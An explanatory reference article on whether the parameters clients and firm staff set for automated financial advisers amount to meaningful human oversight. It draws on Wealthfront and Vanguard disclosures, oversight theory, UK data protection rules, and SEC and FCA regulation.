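# Do human-set parameters amount to real oversight of automated financial advisers?

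## How an automated adviser works and who sets its parameters

An automated financial adviser, or robo-adviser, uses algorithms to recommend or manage investments, with little or no human contact. A client answers questions online, the service proposes a mix of funds, and software buys that mix and keeps it close to the target proportions for years. The appeal is mostly the low price. Morningstar (2025), the investment research company, found a median fee of 0.25% of assets a year across 16 US providers, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser.

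The first firms of this kind promised in the early 2010s to replace human advisers, but they have not. Morningstar estimates US digital advice at $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024, out of a retail market of $36.8 trillion. The main providers in 2026 are Vanguard, Fidelity, Schwab, Betterment and Wealthfront. Only the last two publish a figure for the robo-adviser alone. Betterment managed $69.5 billion in February, according to *Robo-Advisor AUM by Provider* (2026), and Wealthfront (2026) reported $54.3 billion in advisory accounts for June.

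People set an automated adviser's parameters, the values its algorithm takes as given, but the client does not approve individual trades, and usually nobody at the firm does either. Some parameters are client settings, such as a risk score, a savings goal or an on/off option. The rest are firm settings, which managers or engineers choose, such as expected returns, the fund menu and the rule for when to trade. Any control people have over the service must come mostly through these values, so it matters who sets each one.

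The algorithms mostly apply fixed rules and a portfolio calculation that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, rather than artificial intelligence in the current sense. When Morningstar assessed the industry in January 2025, no provider foresaw using AI to generate recommendations, because it might invent answers or leak personal data. That has begun to change on a small scale. M1, an investing app, launched an AI-delivered adviser in July 2026. *Robo-Advisor AUM by Provider* reports that it had two accounts and $633,573 in assets at filing.

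### What the client agrees to

Most of these services use discretionary management, which means the firm trades for the client without asking before each trade. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines this in *Automated investment services* as an arrangement in which the client gives the firm ongoing responsibility to invest "within parameters agreed with the client". The definition would also fit the American firms.

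Under Vanguard's service agreement for its Digital Advisor (Vanguard, 2024), enrolment counts as "an express order to sell" any holdings in the account that do not fit the recommended mix. The client can then no longer place orders for those holdings, while Vanguard may start or halt trading for any reason. The client can still change their answers, move cash in and out, and take the account out of the service at any time. An override is a human decision to stop or replace what the algorithm would have done. Under terms like these, the firm can override a single trade but the client cannot.

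Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, have suggested that firms explain in advance when they might step in, for example to halt trading in a stressed market. *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017), by the law firm Dechert, summarises the guidance.

One-off automated advice is a different product, in which the client answers the questions, receives a recommendation when they first deal with the firm, and decides whether to act on it. A person therefore approves the purchase, but only once, and the firm takes on no duty to keep the portfolio in line with the recommendation afterwards.

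Hybrid services add a human adviser, an approach Morningstar calls the norm. The adviser's usual job is closer to planning than to watching the trading. Vanguard sells three versions of its service, according to the brochure it files with the SEC (Vanguard, 2024). The first is purely automated. The second, Personal Advisor, uses the same discretionary management and lets the client discuss goals with an adviser. In the third, which is non-discretionary, Vanguard needs the client's approval to implement or change a plan. That approval covers the plan, and Vanguard rebalances under it each quarter.

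None of this relieves the firm of its legal duties. American robo-advisers are registered investment advisers, and the SEC (2017) confirmed that they have the same fiduciary duty as other advisers. This is a legal duty of care and loyalty, which requires an adviser to act in the client's best interest and not put its own first. Suitability is the narrower requirement that advice or a trade fit the client's knowledge, finances and aims. The FCA holds the firm responsible for assessing suitability, however the advice is delivered.

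The firm's duty to fit the portfolio to the client is in some tension with its reliance on the client's own answers. Under its service agreement, Vanguard relies on what clients enter "without any duty or obligation to investigate" whether it is accurate or complete, and clients agree to cover losses that arise from untrue or outdated answers.

### From questionnaire to risk score

Suppose a 35-year-old in Ohio opens a taxable account with $20,000 at Wealthfront, a good example because it publishes its method in more detail than most automated advisers. Many financial advisers ask about 25 questions to establish risk tolerance, according to Wealthfront's methodology white paper (2024). Wealthfront asks only a few and fills the gaps with estimates, projecting the client's income growth and saving rate from age and current income.

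Wealthfront asks objective questions to establish a client's capacity for risk, roughly whether they will have saved enough by retirement to cover likely spending, and subjective questions to establish their willingness to take it. It combines the answers into a risk score from 0.5 to 10, in half-point steps. A client who accepts a large risk in one answer and almost none in another gets a lower score than the weighted average of the two, on the theory that inconsistent people tolerate risk less well than they think. Wealthfront also gives more weight to whichever of capacity and willingness is more cautious because, it says, behavioural economics has found that people overstate their risk tolerance.

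That may be good advice, but it means the risk score, the standard example of a client setting, is partly set by the firm. The firm's researchers decide how to score the client's answers, and two firms could turn the same answers into quite different scores without either making a mistake.

Firms also differ in how far the client may depart from the result. Vanguard shows an assessment on a five-step scale, from very conservative to very aggressive, and the client selects a risk attitude. E-Trade and Wells Fargo, as Morningstar describes them, let the client move one step up or down from the recommendation and no further. Betterment puts less weight on feelings about risk and more on how much money the client will need and when. So the width of the client's choice is itself something that managers set. (How much the answers end up mattering in practice is an empirical question with its own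 literature.)

### From risk score to portfolio

A formula from finance textbooks makes it easier to see how client settings and firm settings combine. Imagine only two things to hold, a risky fund and safe cash. The share w to put in the risky fund is:

w = (m - r) / (g × s²)

Here m is the expected return on the risky fund and r is the return on cash, so m - r is the expected excess return. Volatility, s, is the standard deviation of the fund's yearly return, and g is the client's risk aversion, which is higher for people who mind risk more. The rule comes from maximising w(m - r) - ½gw²s², which is the expected reward less a penalty for variance. At the best w, a small increase in w adds as much penalty as reward, so m - r = gws². Dividing both sides by gs² gives the formula.

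With an excess return of 4%, volatility of 16% and g = 3, the share is 0.04 / (3 × 0.0256), or 52%. If the firm's research team raises its estimate of the excess return to 5%, the share rises to 65%, though the client has changed nothing. To produce the same increase, the client would have to lower g from 3 to 2.4, declaring a fifth less aversion to risk.

Multiplying the excess return by 1.25 has exactly the same effect as dividing g by 1.25, so someone looking only at the resulting portfolio could not tell which of the two had changed. Volatility has a stronger effect because the formula squares it. If the firm raised its volatility estimate from 16% to 18% and changed nothing else, the share would drop from 52% to 41%.

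Many services use model portfolios, which are ready-made mixes of funds, instead of solving this formula for each client. Every client with a given risk score gets the same mix. Morningstar counted five risk levels at Merrill, eight at Fidelity Go and 12 at Schwab. Vanguard is a partial exception because it builds each client a glide path, a schedule that shifts money from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches. With model portfolios, a small change in a client's answers often leaves the client in the same mix, while a slightly larger one moves the client to the next.

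Wealthfront has seven sets of 20 portfolios: three sets for taxable accounts outside California, three for taxable accounts in California and one for retirement accounts. To build them it solves a larger version of the same problem, with many asset classes in place of one risky fund:

maximise μ′w, subject to w′Σw = σ², w ≥ 0, weights that sum to 1, and w within a permitted set W

In this version, w is a list of weights, one for each asset class. The list μ holds the expected returns after tax, Σ is a table of how the asset classes vary and move together, σ is the target volatility, and W contains the extra limits on the weights. Wealthfront's staff supply μ, Σ and W. The client's risk score determines σ by matching the client to one of the 20 portfolios.

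Using a fixed volatility target differs from the textbook case, partly in the client's favour. With one risky fund, the risky share is σ/s, the target divided by the firm's estimate of the fund's volatility, so it doesn't depend on the expected return. A client with a target of 8.3% would hold 52% in the risky fund whether the firm expected it to earn 4% or 5% over cash, instead of jumping to 65% at the higher estimate. But if the firm cut its estimate of volatility from 16% to 13%, the share would rise to 64%, again with no action by the client. With several risky assets, the firm's view of which ones will earn more determines the mix at every level of risk. The firm also sets the volatility target for each score.

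Expected returns are the hardest of these inputs to get right. Wealthfront acknowledges that the calculation is sensitive to them and that careless estimates tend to yield "concentrated and unintuitive portfolios". To avoid this, the firm starts with the make-up of the global market and calculates the returns that would make those holdings optimal for a typical investor. It blends these with forecasts from its own statistical model, then subtracts fund fees and estimated taxes. The tax estimate depends on when the investments are sold, so the firm assumes a sale after 10 years for a taxable account and 30 for a retirement account, though our client in Ohio may plan to sell at a different time.

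Caps on asset classes limit the effect of errors in the estimates. No class may exceed 35% of a portfolio except US stocks, which may reach 45%. Taxable accounts hold no real estate trusts, because the funds often issue their tax forms late or correct them afterwards. That exclusion seems reasonable, but it is unrelated to clients' attitudes to risk.

Three more answers, on filing status, household income and state of residence, place the client in one of the tax groups. Wealthfront found that three representative portfolios come within 0.02% a year of the best after-tax return for any combination of tax rates outside California. It also found that state tax rates don't affect which group a client outside California is placed in, so our client's portfolio may depend on income but not on whether they live in Ohio or New York.

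Managers also choose the funds. Wealthfront weighs cost, how closely a fund tracks its index, how easily it trades and how the issuer handles lending out its shares. Vanguard mostly recommends four of its own index funds. Schwab's managers put between 6% and 30% of each portfolio in cash, a firm setting that has a legal history. Wealthfront lets clients rework the recommended mix from a wider selection of funds, which the firm also chooses. Clients who do this have much more say than a risk score gives them.

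### Trades, rebalancing and tax losses

Once the target exists, software turns it into orders using smaller, more technical parameters. Vanguard typically invests a deposit after two business days. It leaves balances under $50 in cash until they are large enough to trigger a trade, and looks to invest once idle cash passes $300 across the portfolio. For small accounts, which can start at $500, Wealthfront runs a separate calculation to pick fewer funds while trying to match the full portfolio's expected performance. Clients see only the trades, and firms seldom explain who sets these parameters. Presumably engineers propose many of them and investment staff approve them.

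Rebalancing means selling what has grown beyond its target share and buying what has fallen below it, so that the mix returns to plan. Without it a portfolio usually becomes riskier in a long rise, because stocks outgrow bonds. Vanguard checks portfolios each business day and, according to Morningstar, rebalances when an allocation drifts by more than five percentage points. Suppose our client's $20,000 sits in a simple mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, under a five-point rule, and bonds stay flat:

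- If stocks rise by 20%, their share reaches 64.3%, and nothing happens.
- If stocks rise by 25%, their share reaches 65.2%, and the software sells $1,200 of stocks to buy bonds.

A three-point rule would have led to a sale in the first case too. The client indirectly chose the 60/40 split, but not how far the portfolio may drift from it. Wealthfront weighs the drift against the tax on a sale and uses incoming cash to buy whichever assets are below target. Ally Invest sets tighter drift limits for small holdings than for large ones and does not disclose those limits.

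Tax-loss harvesting means selling a fund at a loss to cut tax and buying a similar one. If a client's stock fund was bought for $12,000 and falls to $10,000, the software sells it at a $2,000 loss and buys another fund that covers much the same market. If the client has gains elsewhere and pays 15% tax on them, the loss saves $300 this year. Much of the benefit comes from delaying the tax, though. The new fund was bought for $10,000, so if it rises to $12,000 and the client sells, the client owes the $300 then.

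US tax rules limit tax-loss harvesting, in which the program sells a fund at a loss to reduce the client's tax and buys a similar one. Buying the same or a nearly identical security within 30 days of the sale makes it a wash sale, which postpones the tax benefit. The replacement must therefore be similar enough to preserve the portfolio but different enough not to count as the same security. The firm picks these pairs of funds in advance, and engineers write the checks that keep the program from buying back too soon. The client typically just turns the feature on or off, though Vanguard requires consent to a separate addendum to turn it on. A client who turns it on is making a decision about tax and also trusting that the code can track every relevant purchase.

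### What happens to the settings over time

Clients' circumstances and the firm's estimates both change over time. Wealthfront periodically emails clients to ask whether their finances have changed. But it discourages them from adjusting the risk score often, because it regards trying to time the market as among the worst mistakes an investor can make. It suggests an annual review and an update about every three years, unless something significant happens sooner.

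The firm changes its own settings on a different schedule. Wealthfront revises its return estimates as new data come in and occasionally releases new allocations. Because switching can force taxable sales, it first lets existing clients choose to keep their old allocation. This gives clients a veto over a firm setting, which is fairly unusual. Vanguard warned in its September 2024 brochure that changing its method to take a client's partner into account could lead to rebalancing or a new target allocation for affected clients.

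Vanguard asks clients to confirm their profile at least once a year. If a client does not reply, the firm assumes that nothing has changed and carries on, though it reserves the right to remove the account from the service.

Some clients don't supply the settings themselves. An employer can enrol its workers' retirement accounts in Vanguard's Digital Advisor and provide their risk attitude, retirement age, contributions and expected spending for them. Vanguard encourages these workers to log in and replace the employer's entries with their own. If they stay enrolled and do nothing, Vanguard treats this as approval of all the employer's entries.

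## What would make setting parameters count as oversight

If an employer fills in the questionnaire and the worker never logs in, the worker has agreed to a full set of parameters without overseeing anything. A client who chooses each setting carefully and checks the account every few months has a much better claim to be overseeing the service. The two may have identical settings, so the difference in oversight must come from what else each of them does or could do.

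### Instructing, watching, approving and reviewing

People can instruct an automated system beforehand, as when a client chooses a risk score or an engineer writes a rebalancing rule. They can watch it run, ready to step in. They can approve single actions, as when a client decides whether to buy the portfolio a one-off service recommends. Or they can review the results afterwards, using statements, logs or audits.

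Engineers who study automation usually treat instruction as only one part of supervision. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has published a list of six supervisory functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Setting parameters covers planning and programming at most. According to Bainbridge (1983), the human operator's main tasks after automation are to monitor the system and, if it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. Designers may give little thought to supporting those tasks.

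Whether setting a parameter counts as oversight also depends on when it is done. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) separates synchronous oversight, in which people monitor operations live, from asynchronous oversight, in which they periodically review logs or audits. It adds a third category, anticipatory oversight, which seems to include setting limits in advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor a system and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. On this view, changing a parameter can be oversight if it responds to something a person has observed. For example, an analyst who raises a volatility estimate because portfolios have swung more than intended is overseeing the system, whereas the analyst who entered the original estimate was only instructing it.

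*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone prepared and able to monitor a system and intervene if necessary, without having to take part in each decision. A "human in the loop" is supposed to approve a system's actions or be able to stop them before they take effect, and people usually take this to mean approving every action. But the paper points out that a person who rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight. So the lack of trade-by-trade approval doesn't by itself rule out real oversight of automated advisers.

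### Three accounts of effective oversight

An influential philosophical account of meaningful human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The system's behaviour must therefore change when the reasons or the facts change, and good results alone are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It sorted the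 photographs correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

An automated adviser could fail in a similar way. If our client in Ohio loses their job in March, they have good reason to hold less in stocks from then on, but the software will respond only when someone updates the profile.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it does and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail with weapons. Programmers know the machine's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. The same gap could arise in finance if engineers regard the portfolio as the client's choice, and the client accepts that but has little idea how the software made it.

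The account is fairly favourable to parameters because it allows control from a distance. A commander could in principle control a weapon by deciding properly when and where to deploy it, without ordering each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current procedures ensure such control, however, and warn that a person can influence some parts of a process but not others that matter more.

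The account also does not specify whose reasons the system must track, and it allows a system under meaningful human control to pursue bad goals. An adviser that faithfully carried out its managers' plan to favour the firm could qualify, although the client would control very little.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

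- Causal power: they can make a relevant change to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it through, which is hard for someone too bored or tired to pay attention.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues include "adjustments of parameters" among the ways to influence a system, along with stepping in while it runs and reversing faulty decisions. But they exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A risk slider that moved a client between two nearly identical portfolios would be close to a pseudo-option.

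For most clients, the difficulty is probably a lack of knowledge. They want their money looked after, but they may not know what the software is doing or what a setting changes. A firm's staff know far more, but their intentions may be mixed if they must both protect clients and raise revenue. Experience can also weaken oversight, because a client has little reason to check an account closely after five good years. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and they then know less about it when something goes wrong.

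Data protection law is stricter because it applies to single decisions about a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company cannot avoid the restriction by adding a token human reviewer. The UK reworded its version in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define the phrase, but it makes the extent of profiling a factor and lets ministers specify which cases qualify. It allows most such decisions but requires the organisation to inform the person, hear their side, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

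The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposes a more detailed standard in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says a person should review each decision while it can still change. That person needs the ability and authority to alter the outcome, and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. They also need to understand the data behind the decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because they would miss some decisions. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. If a person only enters the data, the decision is still automated.

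Configuring recruitment software is much like setting an automated financial adviser's parameters. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes cases in which recruiters chose how much weight the software should give to traits such as adaptability, and the software then scored the candidates. Hiring managers often studied the high scorers and barely looked at the rest before rejecting them. The ICO treated those rejections as solely automated, even though people had configured the model and a person had clicked the button to reject the candidates.

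By the same reasoning, neither the staff who estimate expected returns nor the client who answers the questionnaire would be meaningfully involved in choosing the portfolio. But the draft guidance also gives some support to the view that setting parameters can count as oversight. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO regards that as the human's decision, which the software only applies. It contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software weighs a person's rental history and payment behaviour to decide whether they can rent a property.

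Rebalancing to a target the client has chosen looks like the payment card case, but turning a few answers into a risk score, with a projection of future income and a penalty for inconsistency, looks more like the lettings platform. The analogy is imperfect because the law mainly concerns organisations making decisions about other people, whereas an investor is both the person affected and one of the people giving instructions. It is also unclear whether assigning someone a portfolio is a significant enough decision for the UK rules to apply, though the ICO lists financial effects among the factors to consider.

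Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether people control a system, and they accept control from a distance. The ICO gives no credit for design work because it asks whether a person took part in a particular decision. An investment committee can control an automated adviser quite well without taking part in deciding what our client in Ohio should hold.

### Four tests, applied to a thermostat

Four tests for a parameter follow from these accounts. They are this reference's working criteria, not an established standard.

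- Reach: does the setting govern what matters? This comes from the requirement of causal power, and from the warning that people may influence only the less important parts of a process.
- Fidelity: does the system obey the setting? A system that ignores its settings can't track anyone's reasons, however carefully they chose them.
- Visibility: would the person learn of a failure? This is the practical side of epistemic access. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of data protection authorities, similarly holds that an overseer needs all the information relevant to a decision.
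- Correction: could the person fix the failure in time? The ICO's insistence on authority to change an outcome before it takes effect is a strict version of this.

A setting can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree, and the result depends on whose oversight is being assessed. A fund's expected return may pass all four tests for the analyst who sets it and none for the client whose portfolio depends on it. The tests also don't cover the person's attention or motives, so someone careless or self-interested could have a setting that passes every test and still provide no oversight.

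Setting a household thermostat easily counts as oversight, although nobody watches it or approves each firing of the boiler. If someone sets it to 20°C, they control whether the room is warm, which is most of what they care about, though they don't control what the heating costs. The boiler might come on at 19.5°C and go off at 20.5°C. The manufacturer chose that margin, much as an automated adviser's managers choose how far a portfolio may drift. If the thermostat breaks, the person feels cold within hours, so they don't need the device to report its failure, and they can put on a sweater while they wait for a repair.

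If the same thermostat, with the same setting, is in an empty holiday home in January and the boiler fails, nobody will know until the pipes have burst. Visibility and correction depended on having someone in the house. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns against assuming that automated systems will always operate under the conditions their designers expected. A parameter that used to be enough may stop being enough when conditions change.

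An investment account is closer to the holiday home, because clients can't feel that they hold the wrong mix of funds. Even a loss may be due only to falling markets.

### The comparison with pension trustees

The best case for parameters comes from an older form of delegation, in which the trustees of a pension scheme hand its investments to a professional fund manager. The argument runs as follows:

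1. Trustees oversee the managers who invest the scheme's money.
2. They do so through a written mandate, and nobody asks them to approve each trade.
3. So a person can oversee investments by setting terms in advance.
4. A client's settings are also terms set in advance, and software should follow its terms at least as closely as a human manager would.
5. So a client who sets parameters oversees the automated adviser.

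Much of this is right. The Pensions Regulator's *Investment guide for DC pension schemes* (2016) says that UK trustees keep ultimate responsibility for the investments even when they delegate decisions. Written terms also bind managers. The pension fund of Ricardo (2023), an engineering consultancy, requires its manager to invest consistently with the fund's statement of investment principles. Software may even follow such terms more reliably than a human manager, who might stretch an inconvenient clause to earn a bonus.

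It would also be unfair to object that the firm shapes the client's settings, because professional trustees, too, get help with their terms from the people they are supposed to oversee. Ricardo's trustee, for example, took advice on its statement from the company that manages the fund and incorporated that company's comments on the draft.

The comparison is weak because trustees don't oversee by mandate alone. Under the *Occupational pensions* part of the UK's Pensions Act 1995, trustees escape responsibility for a manager's failings only if they have taken all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager has suitable knowledge and experience and is working competently. The law firm CMS advises in *Delegation by trustees* that the manager should report back regularly and that trustees need to monitor and review the manager's work. Trustees commonly also receive reports from a custodian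 or consultant independent of the manager, measure results against a benchmark and dismiss a manager who disappoints them. The comparison does show that oversight doesn't require approval of each trade, but not that instructions are enough.

Retail clients have some of these powers. They can dismiss the manager, perhaps more easily than trustees can, since Vanguard's clients may leave its service at any time. Moving a taxable account can be costly, though, if the new provider won't take the existing funds and the client has to sell them at a gain. Clients also need information to judge whether they have a reason to leave.

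Clients can usually see their holdings, trades and returns online, but the figures tend to come from the firm itself or an affiliated broker. An independent check is hard to pay for on a small account. At the typical fee of 0.25%, a $20,000 account brings in $50 a year, which would pay for little of a consultant's time. Clients mostly rely on regulators to make sure the firm meets its duties.

A benchmark makes more difference than one might expect. Suppose a fault costs a client 0.5% a year, and the account's returns have a standard deviation of 8.3%, like the 52% stock portfolio in the earlier example. After n years, the uncertainty in the average return is 8.3/√n. If the fault becomes clear once it is twice that size, then:

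0.5 = 2 × 8.3/√n, so n ≈ 1,100 years

Even a client who knew exactly what average return to expect would have to wait that long. A benchmark with the same mix of assets rises and falls with the account, so comparing the two cancels out most of the noise. If the gap between them normally varies by only 0.5 percentage points a year, the same calculation gives a wait of four years. A determined client could build a benchmark from a couple of public index funds, but would have to know which funds to pick and in what proportions.

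Retail investors may not need everything that trustees have. Sterz and colleagues allow the required level of oversight to vary with context, and a few cheap index funds are easier to judge than a pension scheme's investments. But while a pension manager's bad decision affects the schemes that hired that manager, one wrong setting by a firm can affect every client with the same risk score.

The firm's staff are best placed to catch an error like that. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, describes measures they could take, almost none of which a client can carry out from a settings page. These include sampling decision logs, recording and analysing every override, commissioning independent audits and giving operators the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The checklist also recommends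 planting simulated faults to see whether operators notice, and reassessing the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes.

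## What the SEC and the FCA require, and what their inspections found

Clients can't carry out most of the checks that would catch a wrong setting, so their protection depends largely on whether the law makes firms carry them out. Regulators in the United States and the UK hold the firm responsible for whether a portfolio suits the client, but they mostly let the firm decide how to supervise its algorithm. When the regulators inspected automated advisers, many could not show they were doing this properly.

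### The SEC staff's 2017 guidance

American advisers' binding duties are older than robo-advisers. The fiduciary duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC's *Request for Information and Comments* (2021) explains that under this duty an adviser must have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and, within the scope of the service, monitor the account as often as the client's interest requires. Another rule requires every registered adviser to write compliance policies, review them each year and appoint a chief compliance officer.

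In February 2017, staff in the SEC's Division of Investment Management suggested how robo-advisers might meet these duties. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's collection of documents on digital advice, reprints the guidance in full. A note at the end says the guidance is "not a rule, regulation or statement" of the SEC, and the commissioners neither approved nor disapproved it. Much of it consists of suggestions a firm "may wish to consider", and a firm can ignore any of them if it meets its duties some other way.

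The staff suggest that firms explain to clients how far humans oversee individual accounts. One example they give is a statement that personnel "oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account". A firm can therefore follow the guidance even if nobody monitors individual accounts, as long as it tells clients so.

Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs in on Robo-Advisers* (2017) objects to how SEC staff worded their suggestion that firms disclose when they might halt trading. It argues that robo-advisers don't halt trading but only decide when to place orders, as any discretionary manager may. That is fair as a point of law, but clients would still not know whether anyone at the robo-adviser can step in. According to the SEC, staff at some robo-advisers have limited ability to override the algorithm, even in stressed markets. The SEC holds overrides to the same standard as the algorithm,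 so the resulting advice must still fit the firm's disclosures and its fiduciary duty.

Firms should also consider explaining the algorithm's assumptions and limits, including that it might rebalance without regard to market conditions. Morgan Lewis notes that the adviser generally sets the parameters the algorithm uses to rebalance, and that the firm's disclosure should refer to them. But the law firm thinks only material assumptions need to be disclosed. A client may therefore learn that the software rebalances without learning how far the portfolio must drift before it does.

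The staff had seen questionnaires that didn't let clients add context or let the firm ask follow-up questions. They suggest that firms check whether the questions gather enough information to support suitable advice, explain unclear terms on screen, and flag conflicting answers. One of their examples is a client who asks for a conservative strategy but wants to invest mainly in high-yield bonds, which are loans to riskier companies. A human adviser would probably ask what the client meant. Wealthfront handles inconsistent answers by formula, so the client may never find out that theirs conflicted.

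The guidance comes closest to describing oversight by the firm in its suggestions on code. Firms should consider written procedures for testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, monitoring its performance, and making sure that changes to it don't harm client accounts. They should also consider telling clients about changes that may materially affect their portfolios, and supervising any outside company that supplies the algorithm. The guidance doesn't specify how often to test, what counts as a failure or how quickly to fix one.

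Dechert worried that automated advice would face stricter scrutiny only because software leaves an audit trail and human judgement does not. The trail helps anyone overseeing the advice, even if firms might find the extra scrutiny unfair. A reviewer can enter the same questionnaire answers twice, expect the same portfolio, and find out exactly which rule produced it, which is rarely possible with a human adviser.

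### Rule 3a-4 and the client's right to restrict

The closest thing American clients have to a legal right to set a parameter comes from Rule 3a-4 under the Investment Company Act of 1940. Thousands of small accounts managed in the same way look a lot like a mutual fund, which has to register under the Act. A discretionary programme does not count as an investment company if it treats its clients individually in the ways Rule 3a-4 specifies.

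The main conditions, as they stood in June 2026 in eCFR's *Status of investment advisory programs*, the government's online text of the rule, are:

- The firm manages each account on the basis of the client's financial situation and objectives, and asks about both at the start.
- It contacts the client at least once a year to ask about changes, and reminds them in writing every quarter to report any.
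- Staff who know about the account are reasonably available to discuss it.
- The client can impose reasonable restrictions on how the firm manages the account.
- The client receives a statement of all activity each quarter and keeps an owner's rights, such as voting the shares and withdrawing them.

The rule is a safe harbour, so it protects a firm that meets these conditions, but a firm that misses one has not necessarily broken the law. Whether that firm's programme is an unregistered fund depends on the facts.

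Clients can use a restriction to name securities, or types of securities, that the firm must not buy or must sell if it already holds them, but they cannot use one to order a purchase. The SEC's first draft of this version of the rule would have required firms to manage accounts according to the client's "instructions". The final 1997 release, *Status of Investment Advisory Programs under the Investment Company Act of 1940*, changed the word to "restrictions" because the SEC had decided that individual treatment did not require letting clients give the manager any other kind of instruction.

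Whether a restriction is reasonable depends on the circumstances. According to the SEC, a firm can't refuse one just because it creates paperwork or might affect performance. But it can refuse one that clearly conflicts with its investment strategy or the client's objective, or is too difficult to follow. It can also object if a client has too many restrictions or changes them too often. The firm must then give the client a chance to restate the request. If the client won't change it, the firm can close the account without losing the safe harbour.

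These exceptions matter for robo-advisers. Suppose our client in Ohio doesn't want to own shares in a particular oil company. A manager who buys individual stocks can leave it out, but a service that holds US stocks through a single index fund would have to drop the whole fund. The SEC said that a restriction could be too burdensome if the manager had to keep track of what each fund held, and that a client might not be able to exclude a fund that was the only one of its kind in the programme. It gave the example of a programme that divided money among four funds according to the client's age, and said the programme did not have to let clients exclude any of them. Many robo-advisers are built similarly, so the right to restrict may be of very little use to their clients.

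The 1997 release also dealt with model portfolios. One commenter wanted firms to check that each transaction suited each client before making it. The SEC declined to require this, and accepted that clients with similar objectives could hold substantially the same securities. But it said that using a model did not alter "in any way" the adviser's duty to give suitable advice. Since well before the first robo-adviser, therefore, American regulation of discretionary accounts has not relied on a person approving each trade.

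A non-discretionary programme generally doesn't count as a fund, because the client uses their own judgement to accept or reject each recommendation. But the SEC warned in a footnote to the release that if a client follows every recommendation, this may raise the question of whether the programme is really non-discretionary. Writers on oversight object to rubber-stamping for much the same reason, that a formal power to refuse isn't enough if the person never exercises judgement.

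The rule is more lenient when clients don't reply. The firm must make a reasonable attempt to reach the client every year, and an email with a questionnaire can be enough. If it has tried all reasonable means and heard nothing, it can still rely on the safe harbour. That seems to allow practices like Vanguard's, where the firm assumes nothing has changed if a client doesn't reply.

The SEC recognised that people with small accounts would be less able to demand individual treatment, but it set no minimum account size, partly because computers might make such treatment affordable. They did, but the treatment now consists mostly of a questionnaire. In 2021, the SEC asked whether to amend the rule to cover clients consulting the firm through chatbots. If a chatbot could meet the condition that knowledgeable staff be available, a client might never deal with a person.

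### The UK's suitability rules and the newer regimes

The UK's suitability rules apply both to one-off recommendations and to discretionary trades. In COBS 9, a chapter of its rulebook, the FCA requires a firm to gather enough information about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and investment objectives, and then to make a recommendation or trading decision that suits the client. Since January 2018, many firms have followed a similar chapter, COBS 9A, which implements the EU's MiFID II law on investment services. The UK kept these requirements after Brexit.

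A firm can still limit what it advises on. The FCA's 2017 guidance on streamlined advice, FG17/8, covers personal recommendations that address one or more specific needs without analysing circumstances that aren't relevant to them. Someone at the firm has to decide which questions the service can safely leave out. A service that advises only on how to invest a £10,000 lump sum, for example, might not ask about the client's will or life insurance. But it would need to ask about debts, because someone paying 20% interest on a credit card would almost certainly do better to repay it than to invest.

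The Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023, goes further. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the outcomes customers get, and the board must review the results at least once a year. This makes it harder for a firm offering automated advice to argue that its job is done once the client has filled in the form. If the firm finds that cautious clients keep ending up in volatile portfolios, it should look into why.

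The duty doesn't make firms responsible for every loss. A client who understands and accepts the risk that stocks will fall has no complaint just because they do. But the firm can rely on the client's choice only if it has good reason to believe that the client understood it.

Targeted support, which began in April 2026, relies less on the individual client's answers. The government and the FCA created it for people who can't get, or won't pay for, full advice. The firm defines a group of similar customers, such as people who hold a lot of cash and have no pressing debts. It then prepares a suggestion that suits that group and offers it to customers who fit. The firm doesn't have to assess each person's circumstances as fully as it would for a personal recommendation, and the customer decides whether to act.

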